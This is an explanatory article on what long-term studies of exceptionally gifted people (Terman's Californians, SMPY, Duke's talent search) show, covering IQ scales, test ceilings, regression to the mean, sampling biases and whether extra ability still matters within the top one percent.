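# What long-term studies of exceptionally gifted people show about extreme intelligence

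## How very high intelligence is measured

Since 1921 psychologists have picked out children with very high scores on reasoning tests and followed them through adult life. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began the first large study of this kind with 1,528 Californian children. Julian Stanley began the best-known modern one, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and a team at Vanderbilt University now runs it. These longitudinal studies, in which researchers measure the same people repeatedly over years or decades, and national registers supply much of what psychologists know about what extremely able people earn, whether they seek power, how they treat others and what they value. Some writers on artificial intelligence have also looked to these people for hints about how a mind far more capable than any human's would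 behave.

All of these findings start from test scores, and extremely high scores are hard to interpret. Researchers have described one SMPY group of 320 people as having an average IQ over 180 and, in a later report, as having IQs of 160 or more. The two figures do not conflict, but explaining why requires some background.

### General intelligence, standard deviations and correlations

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this overlap to a single common factor, now known as general intelligence or *g*. It covers reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. But one factor did not account for all the overlap. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) describes current models as hierarchies with *g* at the top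 and more specific abilities below it, such as fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. SMPY's researchers work mainly with three specific abilities (mathematical, verbal and spatial) around a general core.

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of distance from the average. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, about 16 percent score more than one SD above it, and about 2 percent more than two. On today's IQ tests, the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points.

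A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It runs from −1 through 0, which means no linear relation, to +1, which means that either score determines the other exactly. It can also be used to predict one score from the other. If two tests correlate at 0.55, people who score 2 SDs above average on one will score, on average, 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 SDs above average on the other. Unless the correlation is perfect, the predicted score is closer to average than the first score, and the gap between them is larger for people whose first score is further from average.

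### Ratio IQ and deviation IQ

IQ was originally a quotient. Testers divided a child's mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well, by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. Ruf's *More About IQ Scores* gives the example of a six-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old and so has a ratio IQ of 10 ÷ 6 × 100, or 167. In 1916 the psychologist Leta Hollingworth tested a boy known as Child E, aged 8 years and 4 months, and found an IQ of 187, which corresponds to a mental age of about 15 and a half.

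The quotient makes some sense for children but not for adults, because average performance eventually stops rising with age. It isn't useful to say that a forty-year-old has a mental age of sixty. Ratio scores also have no fixed relation to rarity, so a score of 167 can be more unusual at one age than at another.

Modern tests therefore use a deviation IQ. A test's makers give the test to a large sample of people of each age, find where a given score ranks within its age group, and look up how many SDs above or below average that rank would be on a normal curve. They multiply this number by 15 and add 100 to get the IQ, so it only restates the person's rank. Some older tests set the SD to 16 points, and SMPY's researchers also used that convention, so the table gives IQs on both scales.

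| How rare the score is | SDs above average | IQ, 15-point scale | IQ, 16-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 6 | +1.00 | 115 | 116 |
| Top 1 in 100 | +2.33 | 135 | 137 |
| Top 1 in 200 | +2.58 | 139 | 141 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | +3.72 | 156 | 160 |
| Top 1 in 26 million | +5.38 | 181 | 186 |

Scores on old and new intelligence tests are not directly equivalent. When Riverside Publishing released the *Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales, Fifth Edition* in 2003, it issued a bulletin to help users convert from the modified ratio scores of an older edition, Form L-M. In a table on the website Hoagies' Gifted, "profoundly gifted" starts at 180 on Form L-M but somewhere above 145 on the fifth edition. From here on, "profoundly gifted" means scoring in about the top 1 in 10,000 for one's age on a test of reasoning, whatever the numerical score.

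### Test ceilings and the SAT at age 12

An ordinary school test cannot pick out the top 1 in 10,000, because too many children get nearly everything right. *Discovering highly gifted students* (Hansen, 1992) borrows Stanley's comparison with a measuring stick five feet long. The stick can measure most children in a class of twelve-year-olds, but it cannot separate a child of five feet from one of nearly seven. Psychologists call the upper limit of what a test can measure its ceiling.

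Silverman, in *Lost*, complains that IQ tests contain too few hard questions and provide no norms beyond the third or fourth standard deviation. Norms are lacking partly because people at this level are so rare. A sample of 2,000 children, on which a publisher might base its norms, would contain on average only 0.2 children at the 1-in-10,000 level. Any IQ in that range depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, since nobody has counted the people there.

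Above-level testing gets around the ceiling by giving children a test made for older people. Hollingworth tried it on Child E, who later took an examination meant for applicants to Columbia University. Stanley made it systematic by inviting children who scored in the top few percent on tests at their own school to sit the SAT, the American college entrance examination. Most people take the SAT at 17 or 18, and its mathematical and verbal sections each run from 200 to 800 points.

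The SAT separates children who score alike on a school test. Hansen reproduces figures for pupils who had all reached the 99th percentile on tests for their own grade. On the mathematical section, 2 percent of them scored 300 or below, 40 percent scored between 410 and 500, 6 percent between 610 and 700, and 1 percent above 700.

Lubinski and Benbow write in *Intellectual Precocity* that the sum of the two SAT sections is also an excellent measure of general intelligence for students of above-average ability. But they note that if the researchers had tested one of SMPY's groups at 17 or 18, essentially all of its members would have hit the SAT's ceiling and looked alike. A few children hit the ceiling even before they are 13, so for them the SAT too is slightly too easy to measure their full ability. The method is still in use, and *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025) draws on fifty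 years of such talent searches to advise ordinary schools.

### Why one group has two IQs

*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) put the average estimated IQ of SMPY's 320 most able participants at "over 180". *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) gave the same group's IQs as 160 or more. Neither figure comes from an IQ test. The children had qualified by scoring at least 700 on the mathematical section of the SAT or at least 630 on the verbal section before turning 13, and about 1 child in 10,000 reaches either mark at that age. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16, a rank of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to an IQ of 160. The figure of 160 is therefore a minimum that comes close to restating the entry requirement.

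The higher figure is an average, and it depends on extrapolation, that is, on carrying a pattern beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Lubinski and colleagues began with the children who sit the SAT in talent searches, roughly the top 3 percent in general ability. Their mean scores were about 430 in mathematics and 370 in verbal reasoning. The researchers assumed that the sum of the two, 800, marked the top 1 percent in general intelligence, or +2.32 SDs. From the spread of each section (85 and 75 points) and the correlation between them (0.55) they worked out that one SD of the summed score was 140.93 points. Every further 140.93 points above 800 then counted as one more SD, worth 16 points of IQ:

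estimated IQ = 100 + 16 × (2.32 + (SAT sum − 800) ÷ 140.93)

In the subgroup with a mathematical bent, the average scores were 729 in mathematics and 473 in verbal reasoning. A child with those scores would have a total of 1,202 and an estimated IQ of 183. Across all 320 participants, the estimated IQs had a mean of 186 and a standard deviation of 11, and 99 percent exceeded 160. The two reports therefore agree, since one gives the group's average and the other its lower end.

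Reading 186 as a rank is a mistake. As a rank, it would mean one person in 26 million, as the last row of the table shows. The United States had about 230 million inhabitants when these children took the test, so only about nine people of all ages would have been at or above that level, yet the 320 children in SMPY's group averaged 186.

The most likely cause is the unit of measurement. Scores vary less among children who are already in the top 3 percent than among all children, so the SD is smaller and the same score difference equals more SDs. SMPY's own cut-offs can be used to check this. Lubinski and Benbow put the top 1 in 200 at an SAT mathematics score of 500 before age 13, and the top 1 in 10,000 at 700. Based on those ranks, the 200-point difference is 1.14 SDs. With the 85-point SD used in the IQ formula, it would be 2.35.

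The group is still remarkable. Lubinski and colleagues had results for 108 of the participants on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns that was not used to select them. At about 13 they averaged 29.0, more than one undergraduate standard deviation above the average of 21.7 in a sample of 261 undergraduates. "Top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning" is a sound description of these people, but the "IQ 186" figure is the output of a formula.

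### Regression to the mean

Every test score reflects some luck, such as a good night's sleep, a question that happened to suit the person, or a correct guess. Psychologists call the consistency of a test's scores its reliability, which is roughly the correlation between the scores the same people would get on two equivalent versions. They define a person's true score as the average they would get if they took the test a great many times.

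If a child scores +3.72 SDs, the 1-in-10,000 mark, on a test with a good reliability of 0.9, the best estimate of the true score is 0.9 × 3.72, or about +3.35 SDs. On the 15-point scale, that is an IQ of 150 rather than the measured 156. For about two thirds of children with this result, the true score would lie within 4.5 points of 150.

People chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average on another measure, an effect called regression to the mean. Many more children are a little below the cutoff than above it, so a group chosen for passing it will include more who were lucky on the day than who were unlucky. A child's score can therefore fall on a second test without the child having become any less able. This affects every group in this literature that was selected on the basis of one high score.

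The weaker the correlation between two measures, the stronger the regression toward the mean. At a correlation of 0.55, children at +3.72 SDs in mathematics (the top 1 in 10,000) should average only about +2.05 SDs in verbal reasoning. SMPY's data are similar, and Lubinski and Benbow point out that some participants in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics had verbal scores around the cut-off for the top 1 percent. The same calculation applies to traits that ability tests don't measure. If an adult outcome correlates with ability at 0.2, and the relation is linear even at the highest scores, people at +3.72 SDs in ability should average about +0.74 SDs on that outcome, which is noticeably above the mean but far below the 1-in-10,000 level.

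### How well childhood scores last

A second score can differ from the first because of luck on the day, or because children develop at different rates and change rank. Breit and colleagues combined 205 longitudinal studies with 87,408 participants to measure how well people keep their rank. For people tested at age 20 and again five years later, the average correlation between scores was 0.76. The correlation was low among preschool children, rose steeply through childhood, and stayed high from late adolescence into old age. For decisions about an individual, the researchers used a standard of 0.80, which they expected children's tests to meet only after age 7 and only over short intervals. After early childhood, people can largely keep their rank for decades. Among Scots tested at age 11 and again 59 years later, the correlation was 0.67.

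*Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children* (Blanch, Escorial and Colom, 2025) gives far less encouraging results. It used the Twins Early Development Study, which has tested the same British twins at ages 4, 7, 12, 16 and 21. It reported that of the 1,580 children who scored above 115 at age 7, only 16 percent still had high scores at 16. Of those who scored high at 12, 23 percent continued to do so. The correlation between one round of tests and the next rose from 0.32 (ages 4 to 7) to 0.45, 0.59 and finally 0.65 (ages 16 to 21). Blanch and colleagues conclude that schools should not trust early identification, and that identification begins to make sense at about age 12.

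Two cautions apply. Press coverage, such as Dolan (2025), in *Most children identified as gifted at age 7*, called these children gifted, but a cut-off of 115 takes in about one child in six, and most gifted programs ask for something nearer 130. (The article does mention 207 children who scored above 130 at age 7. Most of them lost that standing too.)

The 16 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the article's other results. By definition, about 16 percent of *all* children score above 115, so the figure would mean that a high score at 7 did nothing to predict the score at 16. Yet only 8 percent of the children who began between 99 and 115 scored above 115 at 16. In the researchers' statistical model, the high scorers still averaged 112 at 16, and a group with that average would normally have more than a third of its members above 115. The correlations also imply about a third. Perhaps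 the article counts children who missed the later tests as having dropped out of the high group. Even if a third is the better figure, two in three of these children fell below 115 within nine years, so the practical conclusion still holds.

The age at which longitudinal studies select gifted people therefore matters a good deal. SMPY's participants took the SAT at about 12 or 13, when ranks have begun to stabilize but still change. Some of them would no longer have been in the top 1 in 10,000 as adults, and some people who had reached that level by then were never in the study.

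### IQ as a ranking

A deviation IQ ranks people but doesn't measure how far apart they are in ability, just as finishing places in a race don't show whether the winner led by a second or an hour. With about eight billion people alive, the ablest would have a deviation IQ of roughly 195 by construction, whether they were slightly or enormously better at reasoning than the next person.

Psychologists also chose the normal curve for IQ scores, and nothing guarantees that the step from 100 to 115 covers as much ability as the step from 145 to 160. Lubinski and Benbow write that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1 percent. This is roughly true of IQ points, which run from about 135 to 195 in that group, but nobody has a scale with equal units of ability to test whether it is true of ability itself.

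The scale has no meaningful zero either. An IQ of 0 would be a rank 6.67 SDs below average, not an absence of intelligence. A person with an IQ of 160 is therefore not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 80, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10. Ratios do make sense for particular tasks, since one person can solve twice as many algebra problems in an hour as another, or remember twice as many digits, but the ratio will differ from one task to the next.

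An "IQ of 1,000", sometimes mentioned in discussions of future machines, doesn't define a level of ability, for the same reasons. As a deviation score, it would be 60 standard deviations above average, which would occur in fewer than one in 10^780 people. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. As a ratio score, it would mean a mental age ten times the actual age, or sixty for a six-year-old. Average performance stops rising long before age sixty, so a mental age of sixty doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability.

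## The studies and whom they followed

To learn what becomes of extremely able people, Terman, Stanley and a few others picked children by their test scores and followed them as they grew up. Catharine Cox, a student of Terman's, studied a different question by picking famous adults and looking back at their childhoods. The results of the studies that followed children depend a good deal on who found the children, who helped them and who kept answering the questionnaires.

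### Terman's Californians

Terman wanted to show that most clever children were healthy, sociable and fit to lead, at a time when many Americans thought they were frail and friendless ("early ripe, early rot"). Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000) describes how his assistants searched elementary schools in Los Angeles, San Francisco and the East Bay. They asked teachers to name the brightest and the youngest pupils in each class. They then tested those children in groups and gave the best scorers the Stanford-Binet, the individual IQ test Terman had adapted from Alfred Binet's French original.

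This search produced a core group of 643 children with IQs of 135 or higher. Terman chose the rest of the sample less strictly, adding children from his earlier studies, others whom volunteer testers had found or school principals had recommended, many brothers and sisters of participants, and his own son and daughter. By 1928 he had 1,528 people aged 3 to 28.

A bright child whom no teacher noticed would not have been given the IQ test. The sample had 856 boys and 672 girls, and Terman never worked out whether the difference came from the children or from the teachers. Almost all the participants were white, urban and middle class. Two were African American, six were Japanese American and one was American Indian. The parents in the core group owned more than 300 books on average. Findings about "Terman's gifted" are therefore also about children from comfortable, bookish homes in California.

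Terman's findings are also mostly about the top 1 percent. If scores in the sample followed the normal curve, only about 15 of the 1,528 participants would have reached the 1-in-10,000 level. Lubinski and colleagues point out that nobody systematically studied the few who were profoundly gifted as a group.

### The two boys Terman turned away

Terman's team tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys and rejected both because their scores were too low. Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor, and Alvarez won the 1968 prize for his work on elementary particles. According to Albert Hastorf, a Stanford psychologist who later directed the study, none of the children Terman accepted won a Nobel or a Pulitzer.

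This story is weaker evidence that IQ tests miss genius than people often claim. Roughly one American in a million from that generation won a Nobel Prize in science. Even if Terman's children had been a hundred times as likely to win one, the expected number of winners among 1,528 people would have been 0.15. A sample of this size would probably have had no laureates however well Terman had chosen it.

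The two rejections show that a hard cut-off can exclude exceptionally gifted children. On a test with a reliability of 0.9, a child whose true score is 140 has about a one-in-seven chance of scoring below 135. An overall IQ can also obscure one exceptional strength when the child's other results are more ordinary, which would matter for a future physicist. Lubinski and colleagues give this as a reason for selecting on mathematical and verbal ability separately, since the older method might have missed some exceptional talent.

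### Terman's help, and his critics

Terman planned to stop after describing the children, but he grew attached to them and kept going. He and his successors sent questionnaires every five to ten years, asking about work, marriage, health, politics and religion. Robert Sears, who had been one of the children, took over in the 1970s, and Hastorf succeeded him. Participants were unusually loyal, and some filled in the 1945 questionnaire in foxholes. About 200 were still alive and answering in 2000, so death accounts for much of the later loss of participants.

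Terman also intervened in participants' lives. In 1923 the Los Angeles authorities were deciding whether to send a 14-year-old runaway, Edward Dmytryk, back to a violent father. Terman, who had never met the boy, wrote on his behalf, and Dmytryk went to a good foster home. He later directed *The Caine Mutiny*. Terman helped several participants get into Stanford and other universities, and he sent many letters of recommendation that mentioned the study. During the Second World War he vouched to the federal government for a Japanese American family who feared internment, and the family stayed free.

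Even participants who got no such help knew that a famous psychologist thought them gifted. One retired aeronautical engineer told Stanford Magazine that he used to remind himself of Terman's opinion when a research problem seemed too hard. Others felt burdened by the label or thought it had made them complacent. A quarter of the men and almost a third of the women said that being in the study had changed their lives. Hastorf called Terman's involvement "bad science" and said that nobody will ever know everything he did. Researchers therefore can't work out how much his help affected the participants' careers.

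The journalist Joel Shurkin documented much of this in *Terman's Kids* (1992), including how Terman used his influence at Stanford to help participants. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin had already made a more fundamental criticism in *Fads and Foibles in Modern Sociology* (1956). He argued that a random group of children from similar families would have done about as well as Terman's. This was a conjecture, since Sorokin had not followed such a group, but Terman had not either, so Terman's data cannot refute it.

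In *An Evaluation (and Vindication?) of Lewis Terman*, the psychologist Russell Warne (2018) credits Terman with pioneering work on intelligence tests and the first large longitudinal study. He also credits Terman with being among the first to discuss how schools should identify gifted children, group them by ability and move them ahead. Warne notes that many have nonetheless regarded Terman as a sloppy thinker or worse since the 1950s. Terman was also a eugenicist who pushed for the forced sterilization of people he considered feebleminded. Warne's case is persuasive as history, but anyone using Terman's results today still has to allow for the lack of a comparison group.

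### The five SMPY cohorts

Stanley began SMPY fifty years after Terman's search. Nature (2016) reports that he told his graduate students there would be "no more dry bones methodology", and that he wanted to nurture the children's intellect as well as study it. He originally planned a single survey after high school, but the plan grew into a fifty-year study with surveys at about ages 18, 23, 33, 50 and 65.

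*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) explains how the researchers chose each of the five groups, or cohorts. The first three came from the SAT talent searches described earlier, and SMPY enrolled the children who reached a minimum score on either section. The last column of the table shows how many people are in the age-50 reports.

| Cohort | Years of selection | Who qualified | Enrolled | In the age-50 reports |
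|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1972–74 | SAT 390 in mathematics or 370 verbal at 12–13 (top 1 in 100) | 2,188 | 1,159 (452 women) |
| 2 | 1976–79 | SAT 500 in mathematics or 430 verbal at 12 (top 1 in 200) | 778 | 491 (161 women) |
| 3 | 1980–83 | SAT 700 in mathematics or 630 verbal at 12 (top 1 in 10,000) | 501 | 334 (71 women) |
| 4 | 1992–97 | Top 3 percent on part of a school achievement test at 12–14 | 1,130 | Not yet 50 |
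| 5 | 1992 | First- or second-year graduate students in leading US science, mathematics and engineering departments | 714 | 525 (255 women) |

The cohorts differ in where and when their members grew up, as well as in ability. The first came mainly from Maryland, with many from around Baltimore, and the second from the mid-Atlantic states. The third came from the whole country, and the fourth mostly from the Midwest. A large subset of the fourth cohort also took the SAT and reached the top 1 in 200. The women of the first cohort grew up when many careers were only just opening to them, which complicates any comparison with women ten years younger.

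The fifth cohort consists of graduate students who were about 25 when SMPY enrolled them and had already won places in some of the best programs in the United States. SMPY recruited extra women so that the numbers of men and women would be about equal. Researchers can use this cohort to study what successful young scientists go on to do, but not to estimate how often gifted children become successful young scientists, because SMPY excluded everyone who had left science before graduate school.

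SMPY found only some of the children who would have qualified. About 3.6 million Americans turned 12 each year in the early 1980s, so over four years about 1,400 children would have been in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics, and more would have qualified through verbal talent. But the third cohort has only 501 people. Some of the others probably lived where there was no talent search, or had parents who had never heard of one or saw no reason for a 12-year-old to take a college entrance exam.

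The cohort is also largely white and male. Of the 320 members who answered the survey at age 23, 253 (79 percent) were men, 78 percent were white and 20 percent were Asian. Only two of the 334 participants in the age-50 report (0.6 percent) were Black.

### Why the numbers change from report to report

Different reports describe the profoundly gifted cohort as having 320, 380, 334 or 501 members. SMPY enrolled 501 people, and each of the other figures is the number who answered a particular survey.

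The age-23 survey had 320 respondents. Lubinski and colleagues report response rates of 80 percent for men and 93 percent for women, which imply that the researchers had approached about 390 people, well short of 501. Ten years later 380 people answered, so the team must have found members it had missed before. Another report using the age-33 survey has only 320 participants because it includes only people who had also answered at 23. At age 50, the number of respondents was 334.

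At age 50, 68.9 percent of the profoundly gifted cohort's initial sample responded, or 75.9 percent of those with a working email address. For the graduate students, the two rates were 73.5 and 77.2 percent. The 68.9 percent rate implies an initial sample of about 485 profoundly gifted people, slightly below the 2006 figure of 501.

The older cohorts are harder to reconcile. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, reported on 1,037 men and 613 women from the first two cohorts, with an average response rate of 72.3 percent. But 1,650 people are only 56 percent of the 2,966 whom SMPY had originally enrolled. The likeliest explanation is a narrower definition. The 2014 report describes its participants as the top 1 percent in *mathematical* reasoning, while the original rule also admitted children on their verbal scores.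 The men from the first cohort had averaged 539 on the mathematical section, which is higher than one would expect from a group with a minimum of 390. (The report also gives the second cohort's dates as 1976–78, as does SMPY on its website, although the 2006 table has 1976–79.)

The researchers had childhood scores for all of the profoundly gifted, so they could compare those who answered at 50 with those who did not. The men who answered had averaged 715 in mathematics and 529 in verbal reasoning, compared with 688 and 557 for the men who did not. The women showed the same pattern, with a larger gap in mathematics (639 against 573). The age-50 results therefore lean a little toward the mathematically gifted. When the researchers excluded people without a working email address, they found no differences between those who answered and those who did not.

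Childhood scores cannot show whether the missing participants had done worse in life, though it would not be surprising if they had, on average. The survey of the 1970s cohorts took most people a little over an hour and asked at length about careers, income and family. Someone in prison or out of work might be hard to reach or reluctant to answer. With almost a third of the profoundly gifted cohort missing, a modest difference in how they fared could noticeably change the figures for unusual outcomes.

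The small samples also limit what these studies can show. With 71 women in the group, an outcome reported for 8.5 percent of them represents six people. If none of the 334 people had done something, the true rate among people like them could still be as high as about 0.9 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even Terman's full sample could not rule out a rate of one in 500. These studies therefore cannot establish that gifted people *never* do something, such as commit murder or seize a government.

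In *Study Updates*, Benbow and Lubinski (January 2026) asked members of the first two cohorts to confirm their email addresses for a web survey planned for January 2027, SMPY's first survey of them in about 15 years. Participants will then be about 67 and 62 on average, old enough for the researchers to see nearly complete careers.

### Duke's parallel sample

Duke University's talent search identified 259 children whose SAT scores before age 13 matched those of SMPY's profoundly gifted participants. In *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, Makel and colleagues followed up both groups to see whether SMPY's findings were a fluke.

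Lubinski and Benbow report results for both samples. In SMPY's sample of 320, 44 percent had earned doctorates, compared with 37 percent in Duke's, and 15 percent held patents, compared with 9 percent. More of the Duke participants had published a peer-reviewed article, 39 percent compared with 24 percent. The standard errors are about 2 or 3 percentage points, so the gap in doctorates could easily be chance, but the gap in publications is too large to be. Both samples far exceeded national rates.

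Duke's results make it unlikely that SMPY's were due to a few lucky recruits or to Stanley's personal attention. They are less useful for ruling out the possibility that talent searches attract a particular kind of family, because Duke found its children in the same way, and a shared bias would tend to produce similar results.

### Hollingworth's and Gross's case studies

Before SMPY, most of what psychologists knew about the profoundly gifted came from studies of a few children. Leta Hollingworth, who tested Child E in 1916, spent more than twenty years looking for children with IQs of 180 or above in and around New York and found twelve. Her book about them, *Children Above 180 IQ*, came out in 1942, after her death. The children's scores were ratio IQs, so they are not comparable with the figures for SMPY's participants.

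In Australia, Miraca Gross began a similar study in the 1980s and followed 60 young people with IQs of 160 or more for about twenty years. She compared those whose schools had moved them ahead by two years or more with those who had skipped one year or none. Most of the first group had taken research degrees or entered professions and were content with their lives. Many in the second group had trouble making friends, and several had not finished high school or university. This suggests that skipping years helped, but the schools did not choose at random which children to move ahead. They may have chosen the more confident children, or the ones whose parents pressed hardest, and those children might have done better anyway.

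Case studies of this kind give a much fuller picture of a childhood than any questionnaire, but they tend to overrepresent unhappy children, because families are more likely to consult a psychologist when a gifted child is bored or lonely at school. Lubinski and colleagues note that qualitative studies have suggested a higher risk of social and emotional difficulties among the profoundly gifted. The risk may be real, but referral alone could produce the same impression. Talent searches may have the opposite bias, since they include only children willing to spend a morning taking a hard exam.

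### Cox and the already famous

Cox's *The Early Mental Traits of 300 Geniuses* (1926) was published as the second volume of Terman's series but was not part of his longitudinal study. Cox collected what biographers had recorded about the childhoods of 301 eminent people who lived between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. Raters then estimated an IQ for each person from evidence such as the age at which they had begun to read or write verse. The estimates were generally high, but they tended to be higher for people with fuller childhood records, so to some extent they reflect the quality of the biographies.

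A more basic difference is that Cox began with people who had become famous. She could estimate how many of them had been bright children, but not how many bright children become famous. Suppose that all 301 had belonged to the top 1 percent in ability and had come from a population of 100 million. That population would have included a million people in the top 1 percent, and only about 1 in 3,300 of them would have been among the 301.

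The same arithmetic applies to any list of brilliant rulers, criminals or billionaires. Such a list can show that very able people sometimes live these lives, but not how often. To find that out, a researcher has to start with a group of able people, as Terman and Stanley did, and also count those who lived differently.

### Volunteers, schooling and the missing comparison group

Participation in these studies was voluntary. In the talent searches, schools had to forward the invitation, and families had to accept it and bring the child to the test. The children in Terman's study did not apply, but their parents let his assistants into their homes and answered many questions. Parents who cooperate like this probably encourage their children in other ways too.

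Among the profoundly gifted SMPY participants who answered at 23, 95 percent had used acceleration, meaning that they had moved through school material faster than their age group. Forty-nine percent had skipped a grade, 57 percent had taken college courses while in high school, and 19 percent had entered college early. SMPY and the programs that grew out of it provided some of these opportunities. Lubinski and Benbow argue that enough of this kind of teaching makes an outstanding career more likely. If they are right, SMPY's results probably overstate what equally able children achieve without it.

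The participants also grew up in rich countries with working courts, elections and universities. Terman's group lived through the Depression, and about 40 percent of the men served in the Second World War, but they came home to an intact country. None of these researchers followed gifted children through a civil war or the collapse of a state. In those conditions, a clever and ruthless person has options that hardly exist in suburban Maryland, and an honest career may pay much less.

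The most serious gap, which Sorokin noticed, is that neither Terman nor SMPY recruited children of average ability from similar homes and followed them in the same way. SMPY's researchers usually compare their participants with national figures instead, such as the share of Americans who hold a doctorate (just under 2 percent) or a patent (about 1 percent). Those comparisons mix the effect of ability with the effects of family, schooling and willingness to join a study. Some European researchers have made better comparisons. Psychologists in Marburg followed gifted German pupils alongside average ones, and Swedish economists have used the ability tests that the army once gave to nearly every young man.

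SMPY's cohorts allow comparisons among gifted children. A child who scored 500 in mathematics at 12 and a child who scored 700 had both come through a talent search, usually with a willing family and access to advanced courses. If the higher scorers tend to achieve more, the difference is harder to attribute to how the researchers found them. Their parents' income and education could still differ, but probably much less than either family's would from the national average.

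## Whether more ability still matters within the top one percent

According to a popular view, the threshold claim, more ability makes no difference to achievement above some level, often put at IQ 120. About one person in eleven scores 120 or more, so everyone in SMPY is well past the supposed threshold. If the claim is right, a child who scored 700 in mathematics at 12 should have no lasting advantage over one who scored 500. Some scientists have defended the claim too. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) quote a 2005 article according to which there was little evidence that the very highest scorers on standardized tests had more successful scientific careers.

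People often confuse the strict claim that extra ability makes no difference within the top one percent with two weaker claims. One is that extra ability keeps helping, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The other is that it helps as much as ever, but drive, interests and luck matter more once everyone in the group is very able. A reliable difference in achievement between higher and lower scorers within the group would refute the strict claim but neither of the weaker ones.

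Achievement here means intellectual work that other experts have examined: doctorates, patents, peer-reviewed publications and tenure (a permanent university post). It does not include pay.

### Quartiles of the top 1 percent

Lubinski and Benbow report that researchers divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1 percent, into four equal groups by their combined SAT scores at about age 13. More than 25 years later, those in the top quarter were considerably more likely than those in the bottom quarter to hold a doctorate or a patent, or to have published a scientific or literary work. The bottom quarter had also done far better than Americans in general.

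An earlier analysis used only the mathematical scores of 1,975 people from the talent searches of the 1970s. Lubinski and colleagues report that at age 33, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents, and more tenured posts at the fifty highest-ranked American universities.

Park, Lubinski and Benbow found in 2008 that, among people with the same highest degree, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the mathematical score from age 13. This held for bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, and also when they took the caliber of the university into account. Better universities alone therefore probably don't explain why higher scorers achieve more. The comparison may even understate the effect of ability, because someone who earns a doctorate with a lower score probably has more of something else, such as persistence.

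Family background is harder to rule out. *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947) compared participants with childhood IQs of 170 or more with Terman's whole sample. Fifty-six percent of the highest scorers had fathers in the professions, compared with 33 percent of the whole sample. SMPY's quartiles may differ in the same way, so family background may explain part of the gap in achievement. But the strict claim is wrong at least about prediction, since scores on a test taken at age 13 help predict who will become an inventor or scholar, even within the top 1 percent.

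### From the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 10,000

SMPY's cohorts allow a comparison over a wider range of ability. In the first two, 28 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women had earned doctorates by about age 33. Lubinski and colleagues found that 52 percent of the men and 54 percent of the women in the profoundly gifted cohort had done so by about the same age. Those figures include medical and law degrees. The 44 percent reported elsewhere for 320 members of the profoundly gifted cohort is lower, perhaps because it excludes law degrees.

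The evidence from tenure is less clear. In the age-50 report on the first two cohorts, 4.1 percent of the 1,650 participants had tenure at a major research university. In SMPY's profoundly gifted cohort, 7.5 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university by their late thirties, and 11.3 percent had tenure at any college or university.

*When Lightning Strikes Twice* reports that 7.5 percent of Duke's parallel sample of 259 had tenure by age 40. Only 4.3 percent, about 11 people, had it at a research-intensive university, hardly more than the 4.1 percent in SMPY's less selective cohorts. The combined rate for the two profoundly gifted samples is about 6 percent. The difference between 6 and 4.1 percent could be chance, although the profoundly gifted were about ten years younger when the researchers counted them and had had less time to get tenure.

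The first two cohorts had also produced 85 books, 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents by age 50. Totals like these don't show what the typical participant achieved, because a few people can account for much of the output. One member of Duke's sample, for example, held 43 patents.

The rate of doctorates rises from just under 2 percent in the general population to about 26 percent in SMPY's first two cohorts, a thirteenfold increase, and then only doubles among the profoundly gifted. Some slowing is inevitable on this measure because a rate of 26 percent cannot rise thirteenfold, so the smaller increase does not by itself show that the benefits of ability shrink.

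A fairer test compares the actual rates with those we would expect if the effect did not shrink at all. Suppose that ability and the tendency to earn a doctorate both follow the normal curve and correlate at 0.5 across the whole population, and that 2 percent of people earn a doctorate. Then about 21 percent of the top 1 percent would earn one, and about 47 percent of the top 1 in 10,000. SMPY's actual rates are at or above these levels, except for the 44 percent, while Duke's rate of 37 percent is below. This rough check gives no clear sign that the effect weakens, though other correlations would give other predictions and the cohorts differ in more than ability.

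None of this evidence extends much beyond the 1-in-10,000 level. Some of these children reached the SAT's upper limit, and the samples contain too few people of higher ability to compare. A threshold above that level would not have shown up in these studies.

### Terman's highest scorers

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from Terman's sample. In 1940, Terman and Oden compared 47 men and 34 women of its members who had childhood IQs of 170 or more with the rest. These were ratio IQs, and Terman and Oden doubted that more than 3 children in 10,000 would score that high. The table gives their results for men.

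| Outcome for men by 1940 | IQ 170 or more | All men in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated from college | 85% | 70% |
| College grades averaging A | 30% | 12% |
| College grades averaging below B | 28% | 27% |
| Working in a profession | 62% | 45% |
| Rated among the most successful | 33% | 21% |
| Rated among the least successful | 13% | 21% |

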